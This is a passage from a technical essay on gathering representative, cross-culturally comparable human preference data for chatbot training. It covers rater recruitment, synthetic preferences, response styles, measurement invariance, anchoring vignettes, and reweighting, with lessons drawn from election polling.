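| Comparisons | 27,172 | 233,319 | About 500,000, all synthetic |
| Language | 99% English | 66% French, Italian, Portuguese or Hindi | English |
| What is compared | Replies from 21 models | Replies written to differ | One reply that fits a person's survey answers and one that does not |

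PRISM covers the most countries, but over 40% of its raters came from the United States and Britain, as Agarwal and colleagues point out. That leaves fewer than 900 people for the other 73 countries, or about 12 each. With 12 raters, a share of 50% has a standard error of 14 percentage points. PRISM's raters also wrote their own prompts, so only one person judged each set of replies. If Brazilians and Britons chose differently, they may have wanted different answers or asked different questions.

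Community Alignment covers far fewer countries but has many more raters in each. At least ten people judged the replies to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how people disagree about the same replies. Raters also explained their choice in 44% of comparisons.

Recruiting was difficult even for Meta, which paid between $28 and $90 an hour. The company that supplied the raters usually invited the right mix of people, but some groups were less likely to finish the work. In India, 69% of the raters were men and 74% were under 35. People over 55 struggled with the software and needed help by video call. Meta ran a second round to reach missing groups, then selected a subset of 2,215 of the 3,603 raters that roughly matched its targets for age, gender and ethnicity.

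The subset is still not representative. Meta could not balance it by education, and about three-quarters of its Indian members had completed post-secondary education. Every rater also had to read instructions and write explanations in English, even when judging replies in another language. The Hindi data therefore come only from people who know some English, whose tastes may differ from those of other Hindi speakers.

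### What synthetic raters can replace

PLURAL draws on the Integrated Values Survey, in which trained interviewers questioned 156,658 people face to face in 92 countries, using widely spoken languages. This method reaches people who would not sign up for paid work on a website. Agarwal and colleagues selected 100 respondents from each of 20 countries so that each group matched the national sample in sex, age and education.

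A language model received each respondent's demographic profile and answers to a group of related questions about what people ought to do. It then invented a user with a dilemma and wrote one reply that fitted the respondent's answers and one that did not. If a respondent had put family before work, for example, the user might be wondering whether to take a job far from elderly parents. A model then expanded the replies to make them read more like a chatbot's.

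The synthetic preferences preserved differences between countries. In a test with five countries, software could identify a respondent's country from the survey answers 89% of the time and from the synthetic preferences 78% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. Agarwal and colleagues also tuned models on data from single countries and compared them with national profiles from a separate study of managers. Tuning reduced the error relative to those profiles by 16% for Japan and 28% for India, with the other three countries in between.

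Evaluators in India and Japan judged the tuned model's reply more typical of their country's values than the original model's about 70% of the time. In Brazil they did so 58% of the time, which was not significantly more than chance. But evaluators saw only the prompts on which the two models' scores differed most, and they judged which reply was more typical, not which they preferred. The DPO-tuned models also kept only about 18% of the variation between countries.

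Synthetic preferences are most useful for topics the survey covered, such as religion, family and authority. They can also help a developer find questions that people in different countries are likely to answer differently, before paying anyone to answer them. They are a poor substitute for emotional reactions, because survey respondents never saw a chatbot's reply. If a developer wanted to know whether Malaysians prefer an excited or a calm reply to good news, the language model would have to predict this from their survey answers, age and nationality, and might reproduce a stereotype.

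Values measured in surveys may not predict which chatbot replies people choose. Zhang and colleagues asked 15,000 people in five countries to choose between replies that expressed different values. The values varied along two dimensions that explain much of the difference between countries in the World Values Survey, one of the two surveys behind PLURAL's data. On everyday requests such as travel tips and help with writing, those dimensions did not distinguish one country's choices from another's, although people within each country differed a great deal.

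Generating more comparisons does not add people either. Half a million synthetic preferences still come from 2,000 respondents. With 100 respondents per country, a share of 50% has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points. The synthetic data are also hardest to check in countries where human raters are scarce. Agarwal and colleagues tuned models for Malaysia and Zimbabwe, but Prolific did not have enough participants there to evaluate them.

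### When every reply is alike

Even a representative pool of raters can produce feedback that doesn't show what people want. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, someone tells a chatbot, "I'm struggling with a loss." Some users would like a reply that draws on their faith, and others would prefer a secular one. If all the candidate replies are secular, religious raters can only pick the one they dislike least, and the data won't show that they wanted something else.

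The Bradley–Terry model shows why. Let $t(x)$ be how lively reply $x$ is, and let $w_g$ be how much group $g$ likes liveliness, with a negative value for groups that prefer calm. If the replies are otherwise equal, their scores for that group differ by $w_g\,(t(x) - t(y))$. When the replies are equally lively, this difference is zero and every group splits evenly. Small differences in liveliness are almost as uninformative. Suppose $w_g$ is 1 for one group and −1 for another. If the replies differ in liveliness by 1, then 73% of the first group and 27% of the second prefer the livelier one, and a developer needs about 15 raters per group for an 80% chance of detecting the disagreement. If they differ by 0.1, the shares are 52.5% and 47.5%, and the developer needs about 1,570 per group.

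Replies from today's models are often too similar in this way. Zhang and colleagues scored 21 models on the same two dimensions of values. The first runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular and rational ones. The second runs from "survival", an emphasis on economic and physical security, to "self-expression", which includes personal autonomy and tolerance. In English, the models almost always leaned towards secular and self-expressive replies, and their range covered only 41% of people's preference scores.

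That figure excludes the times when people chose the standard reply from Meta's Llama model, one of the four options. They did so 61% of the time in the United States, 53% in Italy, 51% in France, 45% in Brazil and 35% in India. The standard reply may be popular because it is well written, but feedback from Americans alone would overstate how well it suits Indians. Translation might explain some of the gap between the two countries, since half the Indian participants read the replies in Hindi.

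### Making the replies differ

Developers usually generate candidate replies by running a model several times with some randomness in its choice of words. In tests by Zhang and colleagues, only 15% of sets of four replies included a reply expressing traditional values, and 30% included one expressing survival values. More randomness did not reliably help, because a model can word the same attitude in many ways.

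To solve this, they had one model write all four replies together, with an instruction to "represent diverse values". They call the method negatively correlated sampling because once the model has written a secular reply, it is less likely to write another. The share of sets with a traditional reply rose to 60%, and the share with a survival-oriented reply rose to 53%.

To test whether the extra variety helps training, the team generated replies to prompts from PRISM in three ways. GPT-4o then stood in for a rater who holds a chosen value and picked the reply that best expressed it, and the team tuned models on those choices. The table shows how often GPT-4o judged that a small Llama model expressed the value more strongly after tuning with DPO than before, where 50% means no change.

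| Value to learn | Random replies from one model | Random replies from 21 models | Replies written to differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

One model told to vary its replies was more useful than 21 models answering independently. This shows that varied replies make a preference easier to learn. The experiment doesn't show whether real users would be happier with the tuned model, because GPT-4o both made the choices and judged the results.

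Asking for replies that represent diverse values may still produce four equally cheerful ones. A developer who cares about emotional tone has to ask for differences in tone, and keep the length and information the same so that raters don't just choose the most useful reply. The mix of options also matters. When Zhang and colleagues counted choices of the standard reply, preferences appeared to shift towards self-expression, partly because two of the four options often expressed it.

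*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), an experimental dataset from OpenAI, used a related method. A model listed different views of the ideal answer and then wrote replies from each viewpoint. About 1,000 people from 19 countries ranked four of these replies. They also rated possible criteria for a good answer, such as staying neutral, from −10 to 10, and could add their own. In a follow-up, scores based on these criteria predicted people's choices slightly more than 60% of the time, both for the original participants and for new ones from 31 countries. Asking for criteria therefore helps explain why people choose a reply, and some of those reasons hold beyond the original sample.

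### A recruiting procedure

The developer should first write down whose values the system is meant to reflect, including their countries, languages and ages. Community Alignment aimed for a sample that matched each country's existing generative AI users. That is a reasonable target for an existing chatbot, but it excludes people who stopped using chatbots because they disliked the tone. A company needs a broader target if it hopes to attract those people or if its system affects people who never use it.

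Quotas should apply to combinations of traits, because a pool can meet separate quotas for women and for people over 55 without including any older women. They should also count completed work rather than invitations, since Meta's experience shows that inviting a balanced group is not enough. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10-point difference between two groups on one pair of replies, a developer needs about 390 raters in each group. Small groups therefore need more raters than their share of the population would give them, and weights can restore the correct shares afterwards. A limit on how much each person contributes keeps the results from depending on a few dozen people in a pool of thousands.

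Raters should be able to do the whole job in their own language, including the instructions, the training and any written explanations. This means hiring people who can check work in each language. *Pluralis v0.1* (2026), a test of AI safety in several countries, used bilingual residents as raters. They were well placed to notice local problems, but India had only four each for Tamil, Hindi and Indian English, too few to represent the speakers of any of those languages. Prompts need checking as well as translating. Zhang and colleagues dropped a question about getting a good score on the SAT, an American university entrance test, because it made little sense elsewhere.

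The developer should record at least each rater's age, gender, education, ethnicity, religion, politics and first language, where they grew up, and how long they have lived in their current country. These questions have to be the same everywhere. The suppliers of raters for *Pluralis v0.1* collected different details in different regions, and one did not record religion, which limits any comparison. Raters should be free not to answer. European Union law gives special protection to information about ethnicity, religion and political opinions, so a developer will usually need explicit consent to collect it.

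Quality checks can undo careful recruiting by removing more raters from some groups than from others. Ali and colleagues removed about a quarter of their recruits for failing attention checks, finishing too fast or giving suspiciously uniform answers. Some such checks are necessary, but they can change the result. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) found that removing highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's verdict on harm for 18.6% of prompts. The developer should compare rejection rates across groups before discarding anyone's answers, because a high rate in one group may come from a bad translation or awkward software rather than careless raters.

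Finally, the developer should test the candidate replies on a few people from each group before the main study, and ask them to write the reply they would have liked if none of the options suits them. Zhang and colleagues did this with about 200 people per country and used the answers to decide which values to study. In the main study, raters from every group should first judge a shared set of prompts and replies. They can then add their own prompts, which will cover topics the developer did not think of.

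## Making responses comparable across groups

A developer can recruit the right mix of raters and still learn the wrong preference, because the same score may reflect different feelings in different groups. Suppose groups A and B each make up half of the target population and half of the raters. The table shows how much they like two replies, X and Y, on a scale from 0 to 100, and what happens if a display rule leads people in B to show their feelings at half strength.

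| | Reply X | Reply Y |
|---|---|---|
| What A feels and shows | 60 | 40 |
| What B feels | 30 | 60 |
| Average feeling | 45 | 50 |
| What B shows | 15 | 30 |
| Average of what A and B show | 37.5 | 35 |

People like Y more on average, but X has the higher average score. If the developer knows that B shows half of what it feels, dividing B's scores by 0.5 recovers the true values of 30 and 60, and Y wins. Without this correction, if B shows a fraction $d$ of its feelings, Y's average score exceeds X's by $15d - 10$, so Y wins only when $d$ is above two-thirds.

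Developers rarely know $d$. They might instead *standardise* the scores, so that each group's scores have an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A's scores become +1 for X and −1 for Y, B's become −1 and +1, and the replies tie. Standardising removes B's understatement, but it also removes a real difference in intensity, since B prefers Y by 30 points and A prefers X by only 20. To keep that difference, developers need independent evidence of how each group turns feelings into scores.

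### Habits of answering

Survey researchers distinguish several response styles, including *acquiescence* (agreeing with statements regardless of content), *extreme responding* (favouring the ends of the scale) and *middle responding* (favouring the centre). Harzing, Baldueza and colleagues (2009), in *Rating versus ranking*, cite earlier studies that found more extreme responding in Latin America and more middle responding in East Asia. Product testers see a similar pattern. According to *The Use of Demographics and Psychographics to Study Product Effects*, Asians tend to stay near the middle of the scale when scoring how much they like a food, while Americans use more of the range.

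The labels on a scale can cause part of the difference between groups. Harzing and colleagues mention a study that measured how strong such labels sound. In English, "good" scored 74 and "very good" scored 87, while their Japanese translations scored 91 and 101. The Japanese label for "good" was stronger than the English "very good", so a Japanese rater who hesitates to use it may like a reply as much as an American who readily chooses "good".

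Answers differ less between countries when everyone completes the whole questionnaire in English, perhaps because people who lack confidence in a foreign language avoid decisive answers. If raters in ten countries all work in English, a developer could mistake this caution for agreement.

Nationality explains only some of these habits. He and van de Vijver (2016), in *Response styles in factual items*, found a general style that combined more extreme responding with less middle responding and less acquiescence. It was stronger in poorer countries, but also among women, among less educated people, and when there was background noise or another person present. One correction per country would therefore be wrong for many raters, especially if the developer has recruited mostly graduates.

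A correction that works for one type of question may not work for another either. *Individual and Culture Level Components of Survey Response Styles* reports that different kinds of people acquiesce when questions involve comparing oneself with a described person.

Some apparent habits in how people use rating scales may also carry information. *What if fully agree doesn't mean the same thing across cultures?* (2017) summarises research in which people who had learned more about national differences gave more extreme answers to some questions on the subject, probably because they were more confident. *Response styles and personality traits* (2014) goes further and interprets national response styles as culturally shaped ways of amplifying or moderating what people communicate. If that is right, a Brazilian rater's 5 and a Japanese rater's 4 may express the same liking, and the developer has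 to convert the scores to a common scale as well as translate the words.

### The reference-group effect

People can also use a scale in the same way but judge against different standards. Heine, Lehman and colleagues (2002), in *What's Wrong with Cross-Cultural Comparisons of Subjective Likert Scales?*, call this the *reference-group effect*. (A Likert scale runs from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree".) In their example, men average 173 cm in one country and 183 cm in another. A man of 175 cm may call himself tall in the first country, while a man of 180 cm may call himself short in the second. Their answers then reverse the true order, and the problem gets worse the more the countries differ.

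The idea came from a puzzle about the independent and interdependent selves that Markus and Kitayama described. Heine and colleagues collected 76 published comparisons of East Asians and North Americans on questionnaires about this distinction. Only 42 went in the predicted direction, and chance alone would give 38. Yet 14 academics who specialised in Japan and had spent an average of 24 years there agreed as a group with the predicted direction for all 23 statements in one of these questionnaires.

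The team tested whether different standards could explain the mismatch by recruiting people who knew both countries: 27 Canadians who had taught English in Japan and 68 Japanese exchange students in Canada. The predicted contrast accounted for about 3% of the variation on the ordinary questionnaire and 31% when participants rated themselves "compared to most" people in the other country. The contrast reversed when they compared themselves with their compatriots.

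The new wording might have prompted stereotypes, so Heine and colleagues also analysed ordinary questionnaires from 1,280 people in Canada and 551 in Japan. European Canadians and Asian Canadians, who presumably judge themselves by similar standards, differed in the predicted way, as did Japanese people who had spent time in the West and those who had not. Canadians and Japanese people overall did not differ in that way. The differences within each country accounted for only about 4% of the variation, but stereotypes cannot easily explain why they were larger than the difference between the countries.

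*What Do Cross-National Comparisons of Personality Traits Tell Us?* supports the same conclusion. Countries whose people described themselves as more conscientious did not tend to score higher on behavioural and demographic signs of conscientiousness.

In *What's Wrong With the Reference Group Effect in Cross-Cultural Research?*, Kusano and Jami (2025) dispute the effect. They argue that if people compared themselves only with their neighbours, average self-rated social status should be unrelated to a country's wealth. But in two large international surveys, people in richer countries consistently rated their status higher. This rules out the strongest version of the effect, in which local comparison erases all national differences. However, Heine and colleagues never claimed that people judge themselves only by comparison, and a partial effect would weaken the link with wealth without removing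 it. People may also know more about living standards abroad than about how warmly strangers speak to each other there.

For chatbot feedback, the risk is greatest with questions such as "How warm is this reply?" If people in group A are used to effusive customer service and people in group B are not, group A might rate a friendly reply 3 out of 5 and group B might rate the same reply 5. The gap would reflect the service each group is used to. Asking whether the reply is warmer or cooler than a sample reply on the screen gives everyone the same standard.

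### Measurement invariance

Researchers can test for some of these problems if they ask several questions about the same thing, such as whether a reply was friendly, caring and supportive. In the usual model, a person in group $g$ who feels warmth $\eta$ from a reply answers question $i$ with

$$x_{ig} = \tau_{ig} + \lambda_{ig}\,\eta + \varepsilon$$

The *loading* $\lambda_{ig}$ is how much the answer rises when the feeling rises by one unit. The *intercept* $\tau_{ig}$ is the expected answer when $\eta$ is zero. *Testing for intersectional measurement invariance with the alignment method* sets this zero at the average level of the feeling. The last term is random error. Measurement invariance has three levels, each stricter than the one before.

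| Level | What the groups share | What a developer can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Configural | The same questions measure the same feeling | Patterns of answers, but not scores |
| Metric | Loadings as well | Differences between replies, and how the feeling relates to other things |
| Scalar | Intercepts as well | Average scores |

*The comparability of the universalism value over time and across countries* explains that metric invariance gives a one-unit increase the same meaning in every group. Metric invariance is often enough for a developer, because the intercept cancels out when the same person scores two replies. A claim such as "Indian users find the chatbot warmer than French users do" requires scalar invariance.

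Questionnaires about feelings often achieve metric invariance but not scalar invariance. *Comparability and reliability of the positive and negative affect scales* reports that the loadings for three European Social Survey questions, about being happy, having energy and enjoying life, were comparable in every country. *A cross-sectional study examining the reliability and invariance* reports that a questionnaire on depression, anxiety and stress reached only metric invariance among students in ten countries and regions, so the groups' average scores were not comparable. *Life satisfaction around the world* compared responses given in different languages within each of six countries. Scalar invariance between the language versions failed in all six, although it nearly held in Canada, China and India.

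*A Primer to (Cross-Cultural) Multi-Group Invariance Testing Possibilities in R* (Fischer and Karl, 2019) explains how developers can run these tests with free software. But the tests would probably miss the problem in the A and B example. If people in B halve every answer, all of B's loadings fall by half, but the model fits just as well if the loadings are equal and B's feelings are half as strong. The intercepts also match, as long as someone with no feeling scores zero on every question. Invariance tests detect group differences that vary from question to question, so a habit that affects every question alike can be mistaken for a real difference in feeling.

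Accounting for differences in how countries use a rating scale can weaken a finding, as it did in research on romantic love. Piotr Sorokowski and colleagues collected love ratings on a nine-point scale in 45 countries and found that love rose with a country's level of development up to a point and then fell. Ulitzsch, Henninger and Meiser (2024), in *Differences in response-scale usage are ubiquitous in cross-country comparisons*, refitted the data with a model that allowed countries to differ in their tendency to choose the ends of the scale. The estimated curvature shrank from −0.06 to −0.04, and its 95% interval then included zero.

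In *Reply to: Differences in response-scale usage are ubiquitous in cross-country comparisons* (Sorokowski and Kowal, 2024), two of the original researchers answered that their questionnaire had passed invariance tests and that the correction might have removed real differences. They also noted that countries with high love ratings did not report more social-media use, whereas they would expect both to be higher if people favoured high numbers whatever the question. They tried to run the model with more of their original variables, but their computer crashed after 11 hours.

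The invariance tests are a weak defence because they can miss a preference for high numbers that affects all the love questions equally. But the new analysis doesn't show that the curve was false, because the corrected interval, −0.10 to 0.01, still includes the original estimate. Ulitzsch and colleagues recommend trying several plausible corrections to see whether the conclusion holds. A developer can do the same with the ranking of two replies.

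### When standardising is safe

Standardising is the easiest correction, and it worked well for facial expressions, where it made an American model usable in Japan. It assumes that the groups' true feelings about what they rated have the same average and spread. This is more plausible when every group rates the same large and varied set of replies than when each group rates its own conversations. Harzing and colleagues cite advice to standardise only questionnaires that cover many different subjects. With a narrow set, such as fifty replies that all express sympathy, a group's high average may reflect a real liking for sympathy, which standardising would remove from the data.

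### Anchoring vignettes

Researchers can separate what people feel from how they use a rating scale by having them score something whose level the researchers already know. King, Murray and colleagues (2004), in *Enhancing the Validity and Cross-Cultural Comparability of Measurement in Survey Research*, do this with *anchoring vignettes*, which are short descriptions of invented people. The researchers asked 430 people in China and 551 in Mexico how much say they had in what their government did. The Chinese respondents reported more say than the Mexican respondents, whose country had recently voted out its ruling party in a free election.

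The respondents also used the same scale to rate five people without clean drinking water. These ranged from Alison, whose preferred candidate was about to win an election on the issue, to Moses, who could not vote and suffered in silence. King and colleagues then replaced each respondent's self-rating with its position among that respondent's five other ratings: 1 if it was below Moses, 2 if it was level with him, and so on up to 11 if it was above Alison. This reversed the order of the countries, and showed that 40% of the Chinese respondents had rated themselves below Moses.

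When the scores are numbers, two vignettes are enough for a simple version. If a person gives the lower vignette $z_1$, the higher one $z_2$ and their own feeling $y$, the corrected score is

$$\frac{y - z_1}{z_2 - z_1}$$

In the example of A and B, a developer might describe to them one user who is mildly pleased with a reply and another who is delighted. Suppose A scores the two users' pleasure at 20 and 80, and B scores it at 10 and 40. If each person's scales are adjusted so that these two scores become 0 and 1, B's scores for X and Y change from 15 and 30 to 0.17 and 0.67, and A's become 0.67 and 0.33. The averages are 0.42 for X and 0.50 for Y, so Y wins again, and B's stronger preference still counts for more.

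The method depends on two assumptions. *Response consistency* means people use the scale the same way for the invented person as for themselves. *Vignette equivalence* means everyone understands the invented person's situation in the same way, apart from random error.

Display rules can violate response consistency. Someone who understates their own pleasure out of modesty has no reason to understate a stranger's. People in B might then score the two invented users at 20 and 80, as people in A do, and the developer would wrongly conclude that B's ratings need no correction. Vignettes therefore correct for habits of using the scale better than for norms about showing one's own feelings.

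The assumptions often fail when tested. *Use of anchoring vignettes to evaluate health reporting behavior* compared older adults' ratings of their mobility and thinking with objective measures in eight African and Asian countries, and both assumptions failed between countries. *Challenges and lessons learned from using anchoring vignettes* points out that the two are also hard to satisfy together. A detailed description helps everyone imagine the same person, but makes it harder for them to identify with that person. Because of these failures and the survey time that written vignettes take up, Hu, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Anchoring Vignette Methodology in Health Surveys with Image Vignettes*, proposed conveying the same information in pictures.

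A developer who uses vignettes should ask for the rater's own reaction first, then show the vignettes in random order, with character names that suit each country. King and colleagues offer a statistical model that saves money by requiring vignette ratings from only some respondents.

### Shared replies as anchors

The developer can also use real chatbot replies as anchors, by including the same few in the set each group rates. If group B's scores for these replies are half as far apart as group A's, the developer doubles the gaps between B's other scores. Raters react to the anchors as they do to any other reply, so they don't have to imagine another person's feelings.

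The developer now assumes that both groups feel the same about the anchors, but King and colleagues object that nobody can easily know this in advance. A modest error is enough to spoil the correction. If B feels the difference between the anchors one and a half times as strongly as A, its scores for them will be 75% as far apart as A's instead of 50%. The developer will then divide B's 15 and 30 by 0.75 to get 20 and 40, and both replies will average 40.

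The safest anchors are replies whose quality hardly anyone disputes, such as one that answers the wrong question. Few replies are as clear-cut in emotional tone, but a developer can at least use several anchors and repeat the analysis with each one left out. If leaving out one anchor changes the winner, the groups probably disagree about that anchor.

### What choices remove and what they lose

Asking people to choose between two replies avoids most of these calculations, because shifting or stretching a rating scale cannot change which reply a person rates higher. There are also no scale labels to translate, and local standards have less influence because people see both replies together.

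Harzing and colleagues tested a related format on 1,965 undergraduates and 1,714 business students in 16 countries. The students read about management problems and either rated possible solutions or ranked the best three. Lengthening the scale from five points to seven reduced the effects of response style and language, but ranking generally worked better. One of the tests was whether the answers grouped countries the way an earlier international research project had. That is a reasonable check, but not independent evidence of what the students thought.

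Choices don't record how strongly people feel. Everyone in A picks X and everyone in B picks Y, so the replies tie, just as they did after standardising. If B made up 45% of the population, X would win the vote by 55% to 45%, although the average feeling would still favour Y by 2.5 points. Whether stronger feelings should count for more when choosing for everyone is a separate question, but a developer who collects only choices has already decided that they should not.

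Choices between replies still give some information about the strength of a preference, because people choose less consistently when they like two replies almost equally. But careless raters are also inconsistent. Adding "slightly better" and "much better" to the options gives more information about strength, but it also brings back the rating habits that choices were meant to remove. A sensible compromise is to use choices to find the direction of a preference, and ratings with anchors from a smaller panel in each group to estimate its strength.

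Choices do not correct for display rules, because modesty can affect which reply people pick as well as how they rate it.

### Raters without a preference

A forced choice also produces an answer from people who have no preference. Political scientists have known since the 1960s that people answer survey questions even when they have no opinion, and call such answers *non-attitudes*. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that developers should check for non-attitudes before deciding how to combine raters' views.

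One person in the PRISM dataset scored the same greeting from a chatbot at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. When the same person scored two nearly identical exchanges, the scores differed by at least 15 points out of 100 in 20% of pairs. In PluriHarms, a set of harm ratings from 100 people, 17% of the scores for prompts with the same meaning differed by more than 30 points. Other scores were *constructed preferences*, which people form on the spot from whatever they happen to notice. One rater gave a neutral answer about whether the rapper Kanye West is a good role model 87 points and later 54, perhaps because the answer first seemed balanced and then evasive.

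This matters more because the errors did not cancel out in PluriHarms. The more consistent half of the raters scored prompts about 13 points more harmful than the other half did. Filtering out highly inconsistent raters therefore raised the scores, as well as reversing the 18.6% of majority verdicts mentioned earlier.

That figure doesn't prove that the filtered verdicts were better. Ghafouri and colleagues measured inconsistency by how much a person's scores varied among prompts on the same theme, compared with prompts chosen at random. Two prompts about weapons can differ greatly in danger, so a careful rater who notices the difference could look inconsistent. A small panel's majority verdict also changes easily. In simulations with five raters per prompt, using only the more consistent half changed the majority verdict on 17 prompts, and using only the less consistent half changed it on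 11. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering produces a better reward model.

A practical approach is to repeat 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between, until each person has 15 to 20 repeats. This adds about 5–10% to the cost and lets a developer run the analysis with and without the least consistent raters, then look closely at any result that changes. Repeats will not reveal differences in interpretation, because two groups can both be perfectly consistent even if one takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other takes it to mean comforting. Interviewing 10 to 20 raters about how they understood the question is a better way to find such differences.

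### Raters' passing states

A rater's answers may also depend on how the working day is going. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) suggest in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* that stress or distress could change which replies people prefer. For example, raters who have spent the morning labelling violent material for the same employer may then prefer replies that offer immediate emotional validation. The paper presents this as a hypothesis, with a plan for testing it. Most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation, with little about people who compare chatbot replies.

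In their model, a rater in state $z$ has scores $s_z(x)$ and $s_z(y)$. If a share $\pi_z$ of the answers come from people in that state, the overall chance of choosing $x$ is

$$\bar{P}(x \succ y) = \sum_z \pi_z\,\frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_z(x) - s_z(y))}}$$

Collecting more answers mostly averages out moods that vary independently around a person's normal state, but not the effect of working conditions that push many people in the same direction. Suppose that rested raters split evenly between an excited and a calm reply, while exhausted raters choose the calm reply 70% of the time. If half of the answers come from exhausted raters, the calm reply gets 60%, no matter how many raters there are.

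The effect of long shifts could easily be mistaken for a cultural difference, because developers often hire through different suppliers in different countries. If one supplier runs longer shifts, raters in its country will seem to prefer calm. Developers should record when each answer was given, how long the rater had been working and what the previous task was. They can also repeat some comparisons at the start of one shift and the end of another to see whether the answers change.

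## Reweighting an unrepresentative sample

A developer who has already collected feedback from the wrong mix of raters can partly correct the mix by counting some responses more than others. The usual weight for each rater in group $g$ is

$$w_g = \frac{P_g}{S_g}$$

where $P_g$ is the group's share of the target population and $S_g$ is its share of the sample. In the example of the excited and calm replies, group A is 50% of the population and 90% of the raters, so each of its raters gets a weight of 0.5/0.9 = 0.56. Group B is 50% of the population and 10% of the raters, so each of its raters gets a weight of 5. The 630 raters from A who chose the excited reply now count as 350, and the 20 from B count as 100. That is 450 out of 1,000, or 45%, which is the correct share.

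### Where the weight enters training

In the standard training objective that Liu and colleagues describe, every comparison counts equally. Reweighting multiplies each comparison by its rater's weight. If rater $i$ made $N_i$ comparisons and preferred $x_{ij}$ to $y_{ij}$ in the $j$th one, the reward model minimises

$$L = -\frac{1}{\sum_i w_i}\sum_i \frac{w_i}{N_i}\sum_{j=1}^{N_i} \ln \frac{1}{1+e^{-(s(x_{ij})-s(y_{ij}))}}$$

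The fraction inside the logarithm is the Bradley–Terry probability of the choice the rater made. In the example, this loss is smallest when the excited score minus the calm score is −0.20, compared with +0.62 for the unweighted data. Dividing by $N_i$, as Sana, Wu and Wells (2026) do in *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF*, stops people who made thousands of comparisons from counting for more than people who made ten.

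A developer can also copy the under-represented responses instead of changing the loss. In *Aligning NLP Models with Target Population Perspectives using PAIR*, Eckman, Ma and colleagues (2025) tested this with real tweets and simulated annotators. Half of the simulated population was more likely than the other half to call a tweet offensive, but supplied only three of the nine labels per tweet. Copying those three labels balanced the two halves. The resulting model predicted the share of people who would find a tweet offensive about as well as a model trained on a balanced sample. But copying hardly changed accuracy in classifying tweets as offensive or not, and it did not help with hate speech, which was rare in the data.

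The mix of raters affects the size of the difference between a reward model's scores, and RLHF uses that size as well as which response wins. A developer who checks only how often the model picks the right winner might therefore wrongly conclude that the mix makes no difference.

### The cost in precision

Weighting makes an estimate less precise because a few people now count for a lot. The *effective sample size* is the number of equally weighted responses that would give the same precision:

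$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum_i w_i\right)^2}{\sum_i w_i^2}$$

In the example, it falls from 1,000 to 360. The 95% interval for the weighted estimate is about 41% to 49%, so the data still show that most of the population prefers the calm reply.

With 980 raters from A and 20 from B, each rater from B gets a weight of 25, and the effective sample size falls to about 78. The estimate is still 45% if 4 of the 20 choose the excited reply, but two more would bring it to 50%. The 95% interval is roughly 36% to 54%, which no longer settles which reply most people prefer. (These intervals use the variation within each group. Using the effective sample size alone would make them slightly wider.)

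Hiring more people from A would hardly help. With 20 raters from B, the effective sample size cannot exceed 80, even with a million raters from A. Adding 80 raters from B instead would raise it to about 363.

Survey researchers often limit very large weights, which is called *trimming*. This makes the estimate more stable but restores some of the original bias. If the developer capped the weight at 10 in the sample with 20 raters from B, the effective sample size would rise from 78 to 217, but the estimate would rise to 56%, so the excited reply would win again.

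### When weighting gives the wrong answer

Weighting works only if every group is in the sample, the sampled members resemble the rest of their group, and responses are comparable across groups.

If the sample contains nobody from B, there are no responses to multiply, and the developer can only assume that B resembles some other group. *Improving measurement error and representativeness in nonprobability surveys* (2024) notes that methods for making samples more representative assume the answers are accurate. A weight of 5 also multiplies any error in B's answers, including effects of modesty or a bad translation that make them less comparable with other groups' answers.

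The condition that sampled members resemble the rest of their group is the hardest to check. Suppose that 20% of group B prefer the excited reply, but 40% of the B raters the developer recruited do. The weighted estimate is then

$$0.5 \times 70\% + 0.5 \times 40\% = 55\%$$

and the reward model favours the excited reply again. Weighting still helps, because the unweighted figure would be 67%, but it does not help enough. Any figure above 30% among the recruits from B would produce the wrong winner. Something similar happened when the Chinese students who volunteered for brain scans turned out to be the ones who most valued excitement.

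### What pollsters have learned

Elections are a good test of weighting because the true result becomes known. Chooi (2026), in *The Persistent Non-Response Bias in a Sample-Matched Poll*, studied a survey of 60,000 Americans before and after the 2024 presidential election. The survey company had matched its respondents to the adult population on traits such as gender and race. But its estimates of Donald Trump's vote share in each state, even when based only on people confirmed to have voted, were typically off by 12 percentage points and almost always too low.

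Chooi uses a formula by the statistician Xiao-Li Meng to explain why a large sample did not prevent this:

$$\text{error} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma$$

Here $f$ is the fraction of the population in the sample, $\sigma$ is how much people's answers vary, and $\rho$ is the correlation between being in the sample and giving a particular answer. Among confirmed voters, $\rho$ for Trump was only −0.003, but the square root is large when a survey reaches a few people in every ten thousand. In Texas, the 4,222 respondents were about as informative as a truly random sample of 19 people. In Vermont, 85 respondents were worth 12. (These two figures include respondents who did not vote, so missing Trump voters may not explain all of the error. They also measure the loss from bias, which the effective-sample-size formula above ignores.)

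Chooi deliberately left out the survey's final weights, which used the election result. Published polls did much better. In *Task Force on 2024 Pre-Election Polling* (2025), the American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR) found that polls in the last two weeks of the campaign missed the margin between the two main parties by 3.3 points on average, compared with 5.2 in 2016 and 5.3 in 2020.

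The similar errors in 2016 and 2020 are discouraging, because pollsters had changed their weights in between. According to AAPOR's *Polling Accuracy*, they were much more likely to weight by education after 2016. Global Strategy Group's *Improving Polling Accuracy in 2025 and Beyond* (2025) attributes most of the 2020 error to differences in attitude between people who answered polls and people who did not. The firm's usual demographic and partisan controls had missed these differences.

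By 2024, many firms also accounted for how people had voted in 2020. This may have helped, although AAPOR found that most choices of method had little relationship to accuracy. Polls still overstated the Democratic margin, as they had in 2016 and 2020, partly because they overstated Hispanic voters' support for Kamala Harris. Giving Hispanic respondents their correct share of the sample would not fix that error.

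Mercer, Lau and Kennedy (2018), in *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*, compared weighting methods using more than 30,000 interviews with people who had signed up for online surveys, much as raters sign up for paid work. They checked the results against 24 figures from high-quality government surveys. The average error was 8.4 percentage points without weights and about 6 with the best method, a reduction of only about 30%.

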